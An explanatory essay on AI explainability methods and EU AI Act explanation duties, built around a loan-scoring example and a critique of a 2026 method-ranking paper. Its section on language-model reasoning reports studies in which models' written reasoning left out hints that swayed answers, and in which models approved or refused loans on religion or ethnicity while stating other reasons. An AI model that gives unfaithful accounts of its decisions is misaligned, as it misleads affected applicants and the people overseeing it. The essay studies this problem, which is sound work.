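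*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) defines explanations as answers to explicit or implicit questions that help people understand something. By that definition, a list of Shapley values is incomplete until someone states the question it answers. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude that all attribution methods make assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

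*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why, and proposes choosing the comparison cases to fit that person's beliefs and preferences. This suits a loan officer who can ask the system several questions. A bank that sends thousands of refusals can't ask every applicant which comparison they prefer, so it needs a default. Merrick and Taly's advice to compare rejected applicants with accepted ones is a sensible default, because people who are turned down usually want to know what separated them from those who were accepted. An authority looking for discrimination needs other comparisons, such as between applicants of different ages.

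The bank must also decide whether to explain the score or the decision. The clean record contributed to the score but could not have changed the decision at the current threshold. An applicant who hears only about the score may wrongly believe that paying debts on time brought them closer to approval.

### What changes with a large language model

Suppose the bank replaces the formula with a large language model that reads the applicant's whole file and writes a recommendation. The file may contain thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model generates its answer one token at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Attribution divides up a single number, so someone must first choose which number to use. A reasonable choice is the difference between the probabilities of "refuse" and "approve" at the point where the recommendation appears.

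The model can also generate its own explanation. If the loan officer asks why it recommended refusal, it may give the applicant's short time in the job as the reason. Unlike the methods above, this does not measure how time in the job affected the recommendation. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model generates its recommendation from text that includes these steps, so they can influence it, unlike reasons the model writes afterwards. To test whether a step mattered, the firm can change "three months in the job" to "three years" in the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends refusal, that step was probably not decisive. Without such tests, a firm that treats the reasoning as an explanation is assuming that it is faithful, and it is not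 always faithful.

### Attribution over text

Attribution can show which words in the file affected the recommendation. LIME does this by deleting words and measuring how the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a much simpler text classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

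The choice of reference is harder for text than for a loan formula. Deleting "not" from "has not missed a payment" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting a random half of the words leaves a text unlike the model's usual input. Replacing a whole phrase is often better. The firm could change "started this job in March" to "has held this job for five years" and leave the rest of the file unchanged, which would also give the loan officer a comparison that makes sense.

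Other attribution methods use the network's internal calculations. Integrated Gradients measures how sensitive the output is to each input at every point on a straight line from a reference x′ to the real input x, and adds up the results:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As with Shapley values, the shares add up to the difference between the real and reference outputs. Sarpong and Commey show why the reference matters with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both reference inputs are 0, each input gets half the credit. If the first reference input is 1 and the second is still 0, the second input gets all the credit. With text, the line runs between the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and most points on it don't correspond to any words.

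Language models also contain attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. These weights are easy to display as highlighted words, but Sarpong and Commey cite research showing that quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction. They describe two more elaborate methods. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's attention weights and the identity matrix I represents the information each token carries forward unchanged. Relevance propagation works backwards from the output through the attention and the other parts of the network, keeping the total relevance the same at each layer.

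### Analysis of internal representations

Researchers can also try to find out what a language model represents internally while it reads the file. At each layer, the model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a fact, such as whether the applicant has a new job. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

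A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list of facts to start from. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations h from a small number of patterns:

h ≈ b + Σ aₖ dₖ

Each dₖ is a fixed pattern, b is a constant, and aₖ is how strongly the pattern is present. Most aₖ are zero for any one token. Researchers label a pattern by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. They might label a pattern "new employment" if it appears mainly in passages about recent job changes. The method assumes that concepts correspond to such patterns and that the labels are right. It also loses any part of the activations that the patterns don't reconstruct.

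Researchers test whether the model uses a pattern by changing the pattern and observing the output. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found patterns associated with Texas in the model's computation between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with patterns associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer changed to match the new state, which is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

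The same experiment on the loan file would replace the pattern for a new job and check whether the recommendation changed. The result would depend on the replacement, just as a Shapley value depends on the reference applicant. The firm would also need access to the model's activations. If it uses another company's model through an online service, it will usually see only the input and output text, and would have to ask the supplier for that access.

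## Which explainability methods fit which article of the Act?

SHAP fits the Act's explanation duties best, according to a scoring system that Sovrano and colleagues published in 2026. They rated ten explainability methods and gave each a "compliance score" for Article 11 and Annex IV (technical documentation), for Articles 13 and 14 (information for deployers and human oversight) and for Article 86 (explanations for affected persons). SHAP had the highest score in all three groups. The ratings are a useful guide to each method's weaknesses, but the ranking below first place depends heavily on how the formula combines the ratings.

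### Ten methods and their ratings

To choose the methods, Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys published since 2022, which together covered more than 100 methods. They kept the methods that at least ten of the surveys cited and that can be applied to any kind of model after it has been trained. The study did not cover models that people can read directly, so a provider cannot use it to judge whether a readable model would serve better than an opaque one with SHAP added.

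The list includes SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, ICE curves, Anchors and surrogate decision trees. RuleFit turns the branches of many decision trees into weighted rules. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to steer RuleFit towards the inputs that matter most. DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals at once. CEM looks for the smallest set of facts that is enough to produce a result, and the smallest set that must be absent.

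RuleSHAP is an odd inclusion because Sovrano introduced it in 2025, so ten surveys can hardly have cited it already. The paper does not explain why it made this exception.

The authors rated each method from 1 (does not have the property) to 5 (has it fully) on seven properties. The first three concern faithfulness, the next two robustness and the last two complexity:

- No false positives: the explanation names only inputs that influenced the output.
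- No false negatives: it leaves out only inputs that did not.
- Completeness: it covers the model's whole rationale.
- Stability: similar cases get similar explanations.
- Adversarial robustness: the explanation is hard to manipulate.
- Sparsity: it is short, with few inputs or conditions.
- Level of detail: it is fine-grained.

| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Completeness | Stability | Adversarial robustness | Sparsity | Detail |
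|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Partial dependence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| ICE curves | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Decision trees | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
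| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings. The three authors then checked them against the research literature and changed every one, so the published numbers are their own judgments, although seeing an initial number can bias later judgments towards it. The paper does not report how much the authors disagreed before settling on each number, so it is hard to know whether another team would have chosen a 3 where they chose a 4.

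SHAP's two scores of five apply only to exact Shapley values. Models with many inputs usually need approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which the paper notes can be less faithful.

### From the articles to the properties

The Act does not mention sparsity or false negatives. A lawyer among the authors read the articles and recitals, grouped the explanation duties by audience, subject and timing, and translated them into the seven properties:

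| Property | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | Required | Preferable | Required |
| No false negatives | Required | Required | Required |
| Completeness | Not required | Required, within reason | Required |
| Stability | Required | Required | Required |
| Adversarial robustness | Partly required | Required | Required |
| Sparsity | Required | Not required | Not required |
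| Level of detail | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Scope | One decision | Both | Whole model |
| Timing | After the decision | Both | Before use |

The broad pattern is sensible because an authority reading the technical file needs detail about the whole model, while a refused applicant needs a short account of one decision.

Some of the entries are harder to defend. Article 86 grants a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision", which supports sparsity but seems to let the bank leave out minor influences. Yet the table requires an explanation with no false negatives. If a model uses hundreds of inputs, no explanation can name every one that mattered and also stay short.

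Article 13 requires the instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". Sparsity is the closest property to conciseness, and the absence of false positives is part of correctness, yet the table lists sparsity as unnecessary and the absence of false positives as only preferable. This could be because this paragraph of Article 13 governs the instructions and not the explanation of a single output. But the paper does not give reasons for each entry, so a reader can't tell whether that is why.

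### The scoring formula

The formula first divides each rating by five, so that a 3 becomes 0.6. It then averages the ratings within each of the three groups, giving each property a weight λ that depends on how strongly the law requires it:

group score = Σ (λ × rating / 5) / Σ λ

The weight is 1 for a required property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for one that the law partly requires. The paper lists no weight for "within reason", but its published results come out only with 0.75. SHAP's faithfulness under Articles 13 and 14 is therefore

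(0.75 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6) / 2.5 = 0.88

Its robustness is 0.80, because it scores 4 on both stability and adversarial robustness. Complexity doesn't count under these articles, so the overall score is the average of 0.88 and 0.80, which is 0.84.

A method gets a score only if its scope and timing suit the article. Partial dependence describes a model's average behaviour, so it gets no score under Article 86. LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE explain single cases, so they get no score under Article 11. A provider may still have to cover such methods in the technical file. If the software firm's screen showed loan officers counterfactuals from DiCE, Annex IV would require the file to cover that feature as a measure that helps people interpret the output.

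### The rankings

The paper publishes the three best methods for each heading. The other scores below follow from its ratings and formula.

| Method | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 and Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Anchors | 0.68 | 0.53 | – |
| CEM | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| DiCE | 0.67 | 0.61 | – |
| Partial dependence | – | 0.65 | 0.70 |
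| RuleFit | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ICE curves | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Decision trees | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.30 | – |

The paper ranks RuleSHAP third under Article 86, but CEM and DiCE have the same score. For the technical file, the paper suggests using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence and summarising the results as a tree or a set of rules. For deployers, it suggests showing simple rules on the screen and keeping the SHAP analysis in the file. This is reasonable advice if the firm also checks that the simple version agrees with the detailed one.

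To test the rankings, the authors raised and lowered all the legal weights together by up to 0.2, capping each at 1. The order of the methods within each group of properties did not change, so they concluded that the scores are robust.

This test is too mild to support much confidence, because it changes neither the ratings nor the list of required properties. It still breaks the tie for third place under Article 86. CEM and DiCE move ahead of RuleSHAP when the weights are raised and fall behind it when they are lowered.

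The ranking changes much more if Articles 13 and 14 are read as also requiring sparsity, as the word "concise" suggests. CEM would move up to second place and Anchors to third, while RuleSHAP would fall from second to fifth and partial dependence from third to sixth. SHAP would still come first.

### How an unstable method comes second

Anchors has the lowest possible rating for stability because its search is random and can return different rules for the same case. The paper treats stability as mandatory under Article 86, yet Anchors ranks second for that article. Its group scores are 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness and 1.00 for complexity, which average 0.68, so a perfect score for short rules offsets the failed stability requirement.

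The three groups count equally, and sparsity is the only complexity property that Article 86 requires, so it determines a third of the total, against 22% for stability and 17% for the absence of false positives. Nothing in Article 86 suggests that sparsity should count twice as much as the absence of false positives, though the paper allows users of the formula to weight the groups differently.

Any average of this kind lets strengths offset weaknesses, but a legal requirement usually sets a minimum. If a bank's letter gives the wrong reason for a refusal, its brevity doesn't help the applicant. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and criticises treating all of them as independent and equally important.

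The formula could easily include a minimum score, since it already excludes methods with the wrong scope or timing. If a method needed at least a 3 on every property that Article 86 fully requires, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would remain. Anchors, CEM, DiCE, LIME and decision trees would fail on stability, and RuleFit and ICE curves would fail on sparsity.

The ratings are also ordinal, meaning a 4 is better than a 3 but not by any known amount. Dividing by five assumes all the steps are equal, which the ratings don't establish. If a 4 were worth 0.9 instead of 0.8, with everything else unchanged, Anchors would fall from second place to fifth under Article 86.

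The same division gives a method 0.2 for a property it lacks entirely, although the authors say that silence about a required property should score zero. Starting the scale at zero would lower the scores without changing their order.

The paper warns that the scores do not prove legal compliance and that the ratings are meaningful only in comparison with the other methods in the study. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that a score can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment". SHAP's score of 0.80 under Article 86 does not mean that a bank using it has met 80% of its duty. The paper proposes case studies in which lawyers and engineers would check whether the scores match what the law requires in practice. Until someone does that, the individual ratings are more useful than the totals, because a firm can use them to see which weakness to look for in its chosen method.

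### Other ways to match law and explanations

*Aligning XAI with EU Regulations for Smart Biomedical Devices* (2024), an earlier study by the same three authors, compared the purpose of each legal duty with the questions that a method's output can answer. The 2026 scores leave those questions out. As the loan example showed, a SHAP explanation can be correct and still leave out the reason for the refusal if the bank picks an unhelpful reference applicant, and none of the seven properties would reveal the problem.

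*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of twelve properties and adds five about the process, such as whether people can object to a decision. It then identifies which of the 17 properties the law requires in three areas: the duties of company directors, the right to an explanation under the GDPR, and product safety and liability. The paper does not assign properties to articles of the AI Act, but the GDPR right is close to Article 86. The GDPR right requires an explanation to show why the model reached this result and not another, which the paper calls contrastivity.

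*XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025) reduces the same 17 properties to six and links them to the Act's high-risk areas and to four audiences. Its flowchart classifies a loan decision under access to resources. For the applicant, it prioritizes explanations that are faithful, easy to understand, checkable against expert knowledge, and useful for changing the result.

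| What an affected person needs | Sovrano and colleagues, Article 86 | Fresz and colleagues, GDPR | Němeček and colleagues, loan decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Required | Required, or agreement between several methods | Priority |
| Same explanation when the method runs twice | Required, as part of stability | Required | Not a priority |
| Similar explanations for similar cases | Required | Not required | Not a priority |
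| Brevity | Required | Required, balanced against completeness | Priority, as part of being easy to understand |
| Contrast with another result | Not considered | Required | Priority |
| A way to object | Not considered | Required | Left to the organisation |

All three put faithfulness first, but they disagree about stability. Fresz and colleagues separate two properties that the 2026 ratings combine: consistency (the same case always gets the same explanation) and continuity (similar cases get similar explanations). They require only consistency for the GDPR right. This makes sense for someone contesting a single refusal, but continuity becomes important if the applicant plans to reapply after their circumstances change.

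Anchors, CEM and DiCE have low stability ratings largely because their searches involve randomness. The firm can make repeated runs identical by fixing the random seed, but two similar applicants could still get very different explanations.

Fresz and colleagues are more doubtful about SHAP, which they say does not guarantee a correct explanation. They suggest running several methods and checking whether they agree. They acknowledge that agreement is only weak evidence, and the loan example showed that disagreement doesn't prove an error. For the GDPR right, they recommend combining counterfactuals with information about the importance of each input, roughly as the bank's letter to the refused applicant does. For product safety, they prefer global explanations or readable models.

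### Can a legal requirement have a number?

*How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) rejects the idea behind the 2026 scores, although Sovrano and colleagues say they drew on its method. It describes five technical properties that researchers can measure: complexity, faithfulness, accuracy on new cases, robustness, and homogeneity, meaning that explanations are equally faithful for different groups of people. It also describes five legal properties. An explanation must contain what the applicable laws require, serve the purpose of those laws, and be truthful, intelligible and accessible. According to the paper, the legal properties "do not permit a quantitative analysis or evaluation" and depend on the context of each case.

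They also reject matching each legal demand to a single technical property. A truthful explanation, for example, needs four of the five properties. They propose three steps instead. First, the law and its purpose determine what kind of explanation to look for. Second, the technical properties and the legal demands for truth, clarity and access shape that explanation. Third, someone checks against the law whether the result is enough, or whether the person receiving it also needs to know why the decision was lawful.

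This procedure is closer to how a court would judge the bank's letter, and it can deal with several laws at once. But as Sovrano and colleagues object, it doesn't specify which method the firm should use. A reader can at least see from their numbers exactly where to disagree with them. Eight experts interviewed for *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025) gave some support to both sides. They thought explainability depends on context and audience, but they also found the Act vague and wanted rules for specific fields.

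The 2026 scores also omit homogeneity, which is whether a method is equally faithful across groups. Sovrano and colleagues treat fairness as part of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation of a biased model will show the bias. That does not cover a method that is faithful for most borrowers but less so for those under 25. Such a method could be rated highly while giving worse explanations to the people whose scores the loan model gets wrong.

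A general rating for a method also doesn't account for the model being explained. Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values must add up to the output, so at least one of them has to change when a small change in the inputs makes the output jump. The right stability rating for SHAP can therefore be 4 on one model and 1 on another.

The explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues report how stable an explanation is for a particular model and case. In an example from German credit data, a model refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is that the model would accept the applicant with savings of 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the result. Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could supply such cards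 to meet Article 13, and that deployers could use them to write the explanation they owe under Article 86. The provider would have to test the model on inputs close to each case, which takes more work than choosing a method from a ranking, but the applicant would learn how far to rely on the explanation.

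## Where do explainability methods fall short of the law?

An explanation can fall short of the law because it describes the model inaccurately, or because the law requires information that no description of a model contains. Better software can reduce the inaccuracies, but it can't explain why the bank chose its threshold or what part the loan officer played in a refusal, and it can't provide evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

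### Unfaithful explanations

Even a clear explanation can't satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* if it misrepresents the model, because that ruling requires an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied. A bank may not notice that its explanation is wrong. Anyone can check the loan formula by hand, but for most opaque models nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Researchers therefore have to test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

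*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped ages into bands and observed how the explanations changed. If an explanation tracks the model, the share it gives to age should change most where the model's output changes most. The correlation between the two changes was 0.42 to 0.76 for SHAP but only about 0.10 for LIME, so LIME's explanations hardly followed the output. LIME may still be correct, because it reports a slope, and a slope can stay the same while the whole output rises or falls. Its results also vary so much between runs that noise could hide a real effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but in either case a bank couldn't use LIME's figure for age to say how much age had affected a score.

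Comparing a loan applicant with every past borrower is slow, so SHAP programs use a smaller group, and how they choose it affects how faithful the explanation is. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested several ways of choosing that group on Give Me Some Credit, a public set of loan data. For a decision tree, they compared the three most important inputs in each explanation with those from a calculation that used all the training data. With 100 borrowers drawn at random, the difference exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings in 6% of comparisons. When the program summarised the borrowers as a few clusters instead, the difference exceeded the benchmark in 89%.

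The clusters gave nearly the same explanation on every run, so a firm that checked only for stability would have preferred them. But they change the people with whom SHAP compares the applicant, so a bank that described the result as a comparison with its past borrowers would be misinforming the applicant.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four data sets in 2022. For a neural network trained on US data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders in some cases. The methods tended to disagree more on German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements at work. In a separate survey about how people resolve these disagreements, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such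 as trusting a favourite method, or an admission that the respondent had no way of deciding.

More recent results on credit data are mixed. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to rank the inputs of a credit-risk model. Eight of the top ten inputs appeared on both lists, but owning a home ranked first with LIME and eleventh with SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) found more agreement on the German Credit data, where different methods showed similar patterns for the length of the loan, its amount and the applicant's checking account. Agreement between methods makes it less likely that a result comes from the quirks of one of them, but it doesn't prove the result correct.

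Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange for methods that compute different quantities to agree, and they recommend first checking that the methods being compared explain the same output and use the same reference. The loan example produced several different but correct answers because the methods computed different quantities. But the bank still has to decide what to put in its letter. An applicant told that home ownership was the main reason will check a different record from one told that it was the loan size.

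### Repeated runs that disagree

Hwang and colleagues also ran SHAP five times on the same person and the same trained model, drawing a new comparison group of 100 people each time. For a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most important input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. An improved way of drawing the group reduced this only to 32.0%.

On German Credit the leading input was much steadier and stayed first in about 96% of runs. The rest of the list could still change completely. For one applicant whom the model confidently classed as a bad risk, the top three inputs were the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration in the first run, and savings, the checking account and credit history in another.

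The order of the inputs changes easily when several matter about equally. In the loan model, by contrast, using a random sample of 100 borrowers would typically change the job's share of −22.5 by only about a point and leave the order unchanged. LIME is less stable than SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found that LIME's results for one person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Sovrano and colleagues' stability rating of 4 out of 5 for SHAP therefore looks too high for complex models, while their rating of 1 for LIME looks about right.

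Fixing the random seed would make the runs agree, but the applicant would then receive one arbitrary result presented as the only one. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how much the results vary. Explaining 9,000 predictions took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. At that speed, five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute, so computing time is a poor reason to run the method only once.

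### What theory rules out

Some limits would remain even if the calculation were perfect. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a sufficiently flexible model behaves.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved related limits for a wider range of methods. They start with all the models a bank might be using. An applicant who knows their score can rule out every model that would have given a different one. An explanation should rule out more, and the paper calls it informative only if it narrows down the predictions the model could make for other cases. SHAP and Anchors fail this test if the model can be any decision tree, and counterfactuals fail it if the model can be any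 smooth function.

If a model can be arbitrarily complicated, a counterfactual explanation describes its output for only one hypothetical applicant and supports no conclusion about anyone else. These explanations become informative about other applicants when the model is known to be simple, for example a decision tree with few levels or a function whose output can't change abruptly.

These theorems cover models far stranger than any bank would choose to build, so explanations of real credit models may still be useful. But the theorems do show that an applicant can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is useful. This matters most to someone planning to reapply, or to an authority that wants to know how the system treats similar people.

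Related inputs cause a different problem. Suppose income and savings usually rise together. One version of a model may rely mostly on income, while an equally accurate version, retrained on the same data, relies mostly on savings. If retraining replaces one version with the other, a faithful ranking of the inputs by importance will change, and a ranking that stays the same will misdescribe one of the versions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking can avoid this problem. An explanation can avoid it by leaving such inputs unranked against each other.

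Explanations can also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP results for tree-based and linear models. It concludes that people can face different routes to approval under the two types even when both classify them identically. The advice an applicant receives may therefore depend on which type of model the bank uses.

### Reasoning written by language models

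If a bank uses a language model, the easiest explanation to pass on is the reasoning the model wrote before making its recommendation. Researchers test such reasoning by adding something to the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the addition.

*Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to 12 reasoning models and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged them. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact figures depend on how the texts are judged. Under a second method, the DeepSeek model's rate rose to 97.6%, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's fell from 81.0% to 71.9%.

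Planted hints are artificial. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closer to a bank's situation by testing seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model suggested factors that might affect the decisions and wrote paired versions of each application, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it. The researchers classed a factor as hidden if it changed decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The loan task produced these examples, among others:

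| Model | Hidden factor | Increase in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Proficiency in English | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 2.8 |

When religion changed a decision by Claude Sonnet 4, the model cited religion in its reasoning only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it assessed two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A bank that copied the model's explanation for the rejection into a refusal letter would be giving a false reason and concealing possible discrimination.

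In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found larger demographic effects on the same hiring data, of 6 to 12 percentage points, and found that these effects shrink when models write out their reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore reduce a bias without revealing what remains. Training a model to reason doesn't seem to solve the problem either, because QwQ-32B had as many hidden factors on the loan task as a related model without that training.

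All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for models a bank could buy now. The effects are also small enough that most of the stated reasons could be right, but the applicant can't tell which ones are. The software firm could run the same paired tests before selling its system and report the results in the technical file, which would be better evidence than the reasons the model states.

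### The organisation chooses its own explanation

The bank has to justify the refusal, but it and the software firm also choose the explanation method, the comparison group and the wording of the letter. Because the results vary so much, these choices can determine what the applicant learns. As the loan example showed, the bank can pick a convenient comparison and avoid an argument without lying.

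In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) observe that decision makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence that people could use against them. A dishonest provider can also manipulate explanations, and outsiders struggle to detect this afterwards.

As a safeguard, the firm could set the method, the comparison group and the number of runs in the technical file before the bank scores anyone. A market surveillance authority could then check whether the explanations followed the plan. Annex IV doesn't expressly require this.

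Vague rules make it easier for a company to defend an explanation chosen for convenience. *From Regulation to Interaction* reports interviews with eight legal, compliance and technical experts between December 2024 and March 2025. Several feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the Act. Three said that many organisations lack the staff to use explainability tools properly, and one called SHAP "too technical for most end-users". They asked for clearer standards and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test ways of complying under an authority's supervision.

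The researchers approached 50 people, so the eight who agreed to take part may hold stronger views than most. Their fear that companies will treat compliance as box-ticking is a prediction, not evidence of what companies do. Their complaint about missing standards still holds, because the standard on transparency is unfinished.

### What no description of a model contains

Even a faithful, stable and honestly chosen method would show the bank only how the model turned two facts into a score of 60. Article 86 of the AI Act also requires the bank to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. SHAP has no input for the loan officer, so it can't show whether the officer considered the case or just followed the score. It also can't show why the bank requires 70 points. Only the bank knows these things, so someone there has to write them down.

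People also need grounds to contest the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Such information differs from advice on how to get approved next time, which takes the past decision as given.

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a mathematical question. Let x be the true facts about an applicant, p(x) the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and p̂(x) the model's estimate. The bank lends only if the estimate is above a limit τ. A refusal is wrong by the bank's own standard if p(x) is above τ. The applicant has an even stronger case if they would in fact have repaid. The paper then asks what different kinds of evidence can establish:

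| What the evidence can establish | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| This applicant would have repaid | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Given the true facts, this applicant's risk was acceptable | Errors in the recorded facts, or equally good models that disagree |
| The bank would wrongly decide some similar case | A counterfactual or an Anchors rule that conflicts with a correct intuition |
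| The model misjudges the risk in some similar case | A LIME result that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. The applicant may be right that such an absurd result reveals an error in the model. But the model could be wrong about a slightly different applicant and still be right to refuse this one. Since most models make some errors, the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

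Equally good models that disagree are better evidence. Imagine that the firm trains 100 versions of its model, all equally accurate, and 30 of them would approve the loan. If approval is right, 70 versions are wrong, and if refusal is right, 30 are. Whichever version the bank happened to use therefore had at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general,

probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

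This assumes that the recorded facts are correct and that the firm selected its version purely by chance. The applicant couldn't obtain the figure without the firm's help, because only the firm can train the other versions.

The paper is too pessimistic about counterfactuals when a decision rests on incorrect data, which is common. If the bank has recorded the wrong starting date for the applicant's job and tells her "if you had held your job for more than a year, we would have approved the loan", she can use that sentence and an employment contract showing the right date to prove that the bank should have approved the loan under its own rules. The paper recommends letting people query the model with values they choose, which would help in the same way with any error the bank's letter didn't cover.

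Discrimination is harder to find in an individual explanation. The loan model doesn't use age, so no explanation method would attribute any of the score to age. Only the test results for groups of borrowers show that a score of 60 overstates the risk for people under 25. Even those results wouldn't overturn the refusal of a 23-year-old with that score, because 15% of young borrowers who scored 60 defaulted, which is still more than the roughly 11% who defaulted at the bank's limit of 70 points. The applicant would need further evidence, such as a guarantor whom the model ignored.

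Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the cases with a final result, people who had obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. In one US case, a company's hiring software had rejected applicants over 55. The equal employment agency could show this because it compared results across many applicants, and the company settled for $365,000.

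The contrast between 93% and 9% is much weaker evidence than it appears. Stewart coded all the cases alone and says the way cases reach court almost certainly explains part of the gap. Stewart also counted people who could state a specific, testable claim as having partial access to evidence, so the group with access included people whose cases were stronger to begin with. The cases do support the narrower point that an organisation can explain a decision and still withhold what someone would need to challenge it.

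### Directly readable models

One reply is to use models that people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made this case for high-stakes decisions in 2019, arguing that post-hoc explanations can be misleading and are often wrong. With a readable model, the bank can describe the calculation itself, without a second method that could misrepresent it. Two people who read the same formula will also find the same numbers.

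How much accuracy a readable model loses, if any, depends on the data and on the model it is compared with. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to readable models, and two of the eight experts in *From Regulation to Interaction* called it a real trade-off. One of them said that "we lose a lot in accuracy", but neither gave a measurement, and an opinion about AI in general is weak evidence about credit scoring. The software firm can measure the loss by training both kinds of model on the same loans and comparing them on the 10,800 it held back. If the readable model performs as well, the firm has little reason to sell the opaque one. If it performs worse and the firm chooses it anyway, the lost accuracy belongs in the technical file as a trade-off.

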